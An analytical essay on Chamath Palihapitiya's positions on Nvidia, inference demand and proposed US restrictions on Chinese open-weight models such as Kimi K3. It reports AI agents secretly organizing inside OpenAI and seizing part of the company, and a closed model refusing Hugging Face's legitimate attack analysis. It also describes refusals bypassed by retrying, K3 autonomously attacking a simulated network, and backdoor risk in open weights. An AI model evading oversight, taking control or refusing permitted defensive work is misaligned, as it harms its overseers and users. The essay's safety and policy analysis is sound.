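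He was less definite on All-In. When Calacanis asked whether to ban more chips, Palihapitiya said he didn't know. He worried that controls would push China to get around them by using AI to develop chips that don't need the most advanced manufacturing machines. Groq had done something similar by building its first chip with an older process.

He also doubted that the existing rules worked. Up to a quarter of Nvidia's revenue reportedly came from Singapore, whose roughly 100 data centers used a total of only 876 megawatts. He thought that was too little for so many chips to be staying there. He was right, but Nvidia explained in its annual report that customers used Singapore for billing and that less than 2% of its sales were shipped there. Some smuggling may still have happened. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Palihapitiya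 called the claim that all of these chips went on to China "enormous" and said nobody knew where they ended up.

### Nvidia and the demand for inference

In April 2024, Palihapitiya said that inference would be 100 times larger than training. R1 fitted that forecast because customers pay mainly to run a model that is free and capable. In his X post, he named Nvidia as the large technology company most exposed to the change and Tesla as the least exposed.

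Inference has grown as he expected, but its ratio to training is still far below 100 to 1. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that inference would take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025. That is two to one, whereas his forecast would leave training with about 1% of the total. He could still be right eventually. Patel expects inference to become a bigger market than oil, according to Sequoia Capital. But the labs have kept spending more on training too, and Palihapitiya's ratio requires that spending to fall far behind spending on inference.

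Kalanick gave the best argument on the episode against selling Nvidia. When AI gets cheap, he said, people will use much more of it, and total spending could rise. Sacks identified this as the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether spending rises depends on how strongly demand responds. If the price of a token falls by 90%, customers have to use more than ten times as many tokens to spend more in total.

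Nvidia's results fit this argument much better than the panic. Its revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, nearly three times as much. Nvidia reported that $107.6 billion of this came from data centers. It kept almost 75% of its revenue after direct costs. If its customers could easily have switched to another chip, it would normally have had to cut its prices.

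Nvidia expects revenue to grow to about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no sales of data center computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These figures show that R1 did no lasting damage to Nvidia's sales, though they don't prove the Jevons paradox by themselves, because much of the money comes from companies building ahead of demand.

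Palihapitiya's forecast of more varied hardware has held up better than his warning about Nvidia. He said on All-In that relying on one company's chips and software created "a single point of failure" and that buyers would spread their risk. In 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use about a million of Google's TPUs (listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI hardware’ directory*). Patel says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's different model designs are pulling them toward different chips. DeepSeek may also be moving away from Nvidia. Palihapitiya's Social Capital newsletter of October 4, 2026, has the headline "DeepSeek Challenges Nvidia's Software Lead in China".

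He seems to have underestimated how many chipmakers the market could support. Buyers could add Google's chips and still order more from Nvidia, because they needed more computing than either company could supply. Nvidia also had the money to bring in a competing design, as it did in its deal with Groq.

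## Why does he oppose restricting open models, and does his case hold?

Palihapitiya thinks restricting open models would leave American companies paying far more for AI than their foreign rivals, and that the main beneficiaries would be investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. He made this case in the summer of 2026, when a new Chinese model had revived talk in Washington of a ban. There are good reasons to oppose a ban, but his figures greatly overstate what one would cost, and he doesn't answer the main safety objection to open weights.

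### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third overall, behind Fable 5 and Sol and about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

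Officials had been considering ways to keep Chinese models out since 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department thought about putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively prevent Americans from accessing their models without a license. The White House considered making companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of those colleagues had left by the time K3 appeared.

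The administration then narrowed its position. Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that it backed open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made it unlikely that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train K3.

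The officials were targeting Chinese models, while Palihapitiya describes a campaign to "shut down open source". But restricting Chinese models would still affect much of open source, because Chinese labs make many of the best open models.

The US government has done little so far to restrict open models. In August the White House settled on a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review and leaves released open models unrestricted, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October no Chinese lab was on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Congress was considering two narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and a section of the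 Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), but it did not ban the use of their models.

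### The price comparison

Palihapitiya's main argument is about cost. He warned that American companies would pay "$26-56" per million tokens while their rivals paid "$0.50-1". A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month would pay $260,000 to $560,000 a month at the higher prices and $5,000 to $10,000 at the lower ones.

He used similar figures on CNBC, where he called a million tokens a "barrel of intelligence". He said a barrel cost $26 from OpenAI and $56 from Anthropic, but $1 from Elon Musk or Google and $0.50 from Chinese companies, according to Webull's *Chamath Palihapitiya Says Meta and Elon Musk Could End the '$50 Barrel of Intelligence' Era*. Meta was about to charge $1.50. He estimated that the cheaper models were 80 to 95% as good.

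This list undermines his warning. Musk, Google and Meta are all American sellers, so a company that lost access to Chinese models could still buy a barrel for a dollar. It would have to pay $26 to $56 only if the restrictions removed those three as well.

His figures for the closed labs also look too high. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), so no mixture of the two could cost his $56 at standard rates. Sol cost $5 and $30 in July, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A customer would pay his $26 only if about 84% of the tokens were output. In most real use, most tokens are input, because an agent on a long task resends the same instructions and files to the model at every step. Sellers charge much less for this repeated, or cached, input.

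Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* assumes a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. At Moonshot's prices, a million tokens then cost:

(0.7 × $0.30) + (0.2 × $3) + (0.1 × $15) = $2.31

The same calculation gives $4.35 per million tokens for Sol at its July prices and about $7.70 for Fable 5, assuming Fable 5's cached input cost a tenth of the normal rate. The company with 10 billion tokens a month would pay $23,100 for K3, $43,500 for Sol or $77,000 for Fable 5. K3's savings are large, but the closed models cost about two or three times as much here, far less than the 26 to 112 times that Palihapitiya's figures imply.

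Even this comparison assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens. Willison points out that reasoning models can use very different amounts to solve the same problem. Artificial Analysis deals with this by measuring what each model costs per task in its tests. These were its results in July:

| Model | Weights | Overall score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Above 57 | $1.04 |
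| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | About 57 | $1.80 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | $0.04 |

K3, the open model that started the panic, was only about 10% cheaper than Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 26 times cheaper, the sort of gap Palihapitiya describes, but it is much weaker.

He could rightly reply that most office work doesn't need the best model. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*. But a model that is "80 to 95% as good" can fall much further behind on a long task. If a job has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 36%.

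He said on All-In in October 2025 that his company 8090 had moved many of its workloads to Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, because it was much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But 8090's coding tools still ran on Anthropic's models, which he called excellent and really expensive. 8090 was running K2 on chips from Groq, in which he was still a shareholder.

Hosting K3 independently doesn't bring the price down to his figures either. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a company needs a lot of expensive chips to run it. Artificial Analysis lists 11 providers that rent it out. One of them, Doubleword, charges the same as Moonshot for immediate answers and half as much for overnight answers.

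Palihapitiya's argument would be stronger if he focused on how open models affect other companies' prices. On July 30, two weeks after K3 came out, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%. It cut Sol's price in August. By November the newest Sol cost $2 and $10 per million tokens, the same as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had small models at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI emphasized efficiency when it announced the July cuts, and it also faced American competitors. It's impossible to say how much K3 contributed, but banning it would have removed some of the pressure to cut prices.

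### Cyberdefense

He makes the same argument about the military. If AI costs the United States many times more than it costs an adversary, he says, American cyberdefenders will have less of it to use.

Britain's AI Security Institute has found price gaps of this kind. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. The gap was much smaller between Opus 4.6, which cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12.

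Cheap tokens are less useful when the model can't do the job. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing centers, tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3 also completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

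According to Webull, Palihapitiya said on CNBC that companies would still need premium models for complex work such as cybersecurity. That is hard to reconcile with his warning that losing cheap models would weaken the country's defenses.

The best example for his side is about access rather than price. According to Just Security, when one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyze the attack. The model refused because the request looked like hacking, so Hugging Face ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. A defender in that position needs a model that no supplier can switch off or restrict, and the Pentagon would lose access to several of the strongest such models under the Senate's defense bill.

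### Whose interests would a ban serve?

Palihapitiya also says restrictions would protect the investors in two labs, with China as the excuse. His All-In co-host David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of the same thing in July. A source close to the administration told Axios that AI labs or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

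The labs' public positions don't fit this very well. 179 companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict open-weight models, and OpenAI later signed too. Anthropic did not, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban, and acknowledged that one "would protect US AI companies from competition". OpenAI may have said something different in private, but Palihapitiya would need more than one anonymous source to show it.

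He is right that both labs would gain from a ban on open models, whether or not they asked for it. He also has a financial interest in keeping open models available, because his company, 8090, pays for the models it uses.

Anthropic does want the government to act against large-scale distillation, and *Just Security* argues that this could become an indirect ban on Chinese models, based on unproven allegations. Technical defenses are a less drastic remedy. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced some in October that, by its own account, cut the reasoning a distiller could extract by 90 to 99%. Sacks suggested that such measures might make government action less urgent.

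On August 30 Palihapitiya predicted a second phase of the campaign. He was responding to an article by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about groups of AI agents that had organized themselves inside OpenAI over three months without people noticing. Patel wrote that the last group took over part of the company. Palihapitiya called the article "extremely meticulous" but wrote "BUYER BEWARE" above it, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used to shut* (2026). He expected people to argue that if OpenAI couldn't control its closed models, letting everyone run open ones would be far worse.

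The measures before Congress in October were about Chinese models in government systems, so they don't confirm his prediction. He also didn't explain what was wrong with the argument he expected. That argument has some merit, because OpenAI could at least shut down its agents once it found them, and nobody could shut down every copy of an open model. But this failure happened at a closed lab, so keeping the weights private did not prevent it.

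### The safety case

The usual safety argument against open weights is that mistakes are permanent. A closed lab can watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards or withdraw a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. AISI found that existing safeguards were already weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused to help with a hacking task, but the researchers could usually get past a refusal with only a few more attempts.

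K3 was more capable, but its safeguards were no better. They didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. It completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks can be harder to attack. Moonshot published the weights four days after the results came out.

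The lag between open and closed models gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get something similar without safeguards. But AISI estimated that the leading open models were only 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and many organizations take longer than a few months to fix their systems.

Amodei is more worried about biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. AISI's results cover only hacking, so they don't test this. If he is right, a lag of a few months would give almost no protection.

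Palihapitiya's arguments about prices and investors don't address the risk of misuse. A model can help someone build a weapon even if it is cheap and its critics are self-interested.

A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models wouldn't address this danger either, which helps Palihapitiya's case. As Amodei himself says, the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses, and they could still download the weights. The safety concern is a much stronger argument for testing models before release than for such a ban. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he admits that China would have to take part for this to work.

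### Relying on Chinese models

Others worry about dependence on Chinese models. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the commerce secretary on July 29 that American companies were relying on them more and more. That month Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on the OpenRouter marketplace, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

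Relying on a Chinese open-weight model is less dangerous than relying on a Chinese online service. Tom's Hardware notes that an American company can run the model on its own servers and keep its data there. The Chinese developer also can't change or withdraw the company's copy. This is a fair reply for Palihapitiya to make, and 8090's use of K2 on Groq's chips illustrates it.

Running a Chinese model on American servers doesn't remove every risk. Its weights could still contain a backdoor, meaning harmful behavior that a particular input sets off. Companies would also depend on Chinese labs for the next version, and those labs could stop publishing weights or tighten their licenses. K3's license already restricts some commercial use. A strong American open model would be the best protection, which is one reason Palihapitiya wanted Meta or Musk to supply one.

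### His 2023 essay

Palihapitiya used to support regulation much more strongly. In "The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", an essay for The Information dated May 9, 2023 on his website, he argued that federal oversight was needed to keep people safe and to let the technology grow sustainably. He called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism" and criticized people in technology who recoil at the mention of it. The month before, on All-In, he had suggested an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new drugs.

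Someone can consistently want independent experts to check powerful models and think it is a bad idea to ban them because they are Chinese. *Just Security* takes roughly that position, proposing that every capable model, American or Chinese, have to pass the same tests to stay on the American market. The joint study of K3 came out within a week of the model's release, so at least some of this testing is practical.

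But an agency like the one he described in 2023 would be hardest on open models. It could let a closed lab release a risky model with monitoring and withdraw it if something went wrong, but it could stop an open model only before release. Palihapitiya doesn't appear to have explained publicly whether he still wants such an agency or how it would treat a model like K3. For now, Amodei's call for mandatory safety tests is closer to Palihapitiya's 2023 proposal than his own 2026 arguments are.
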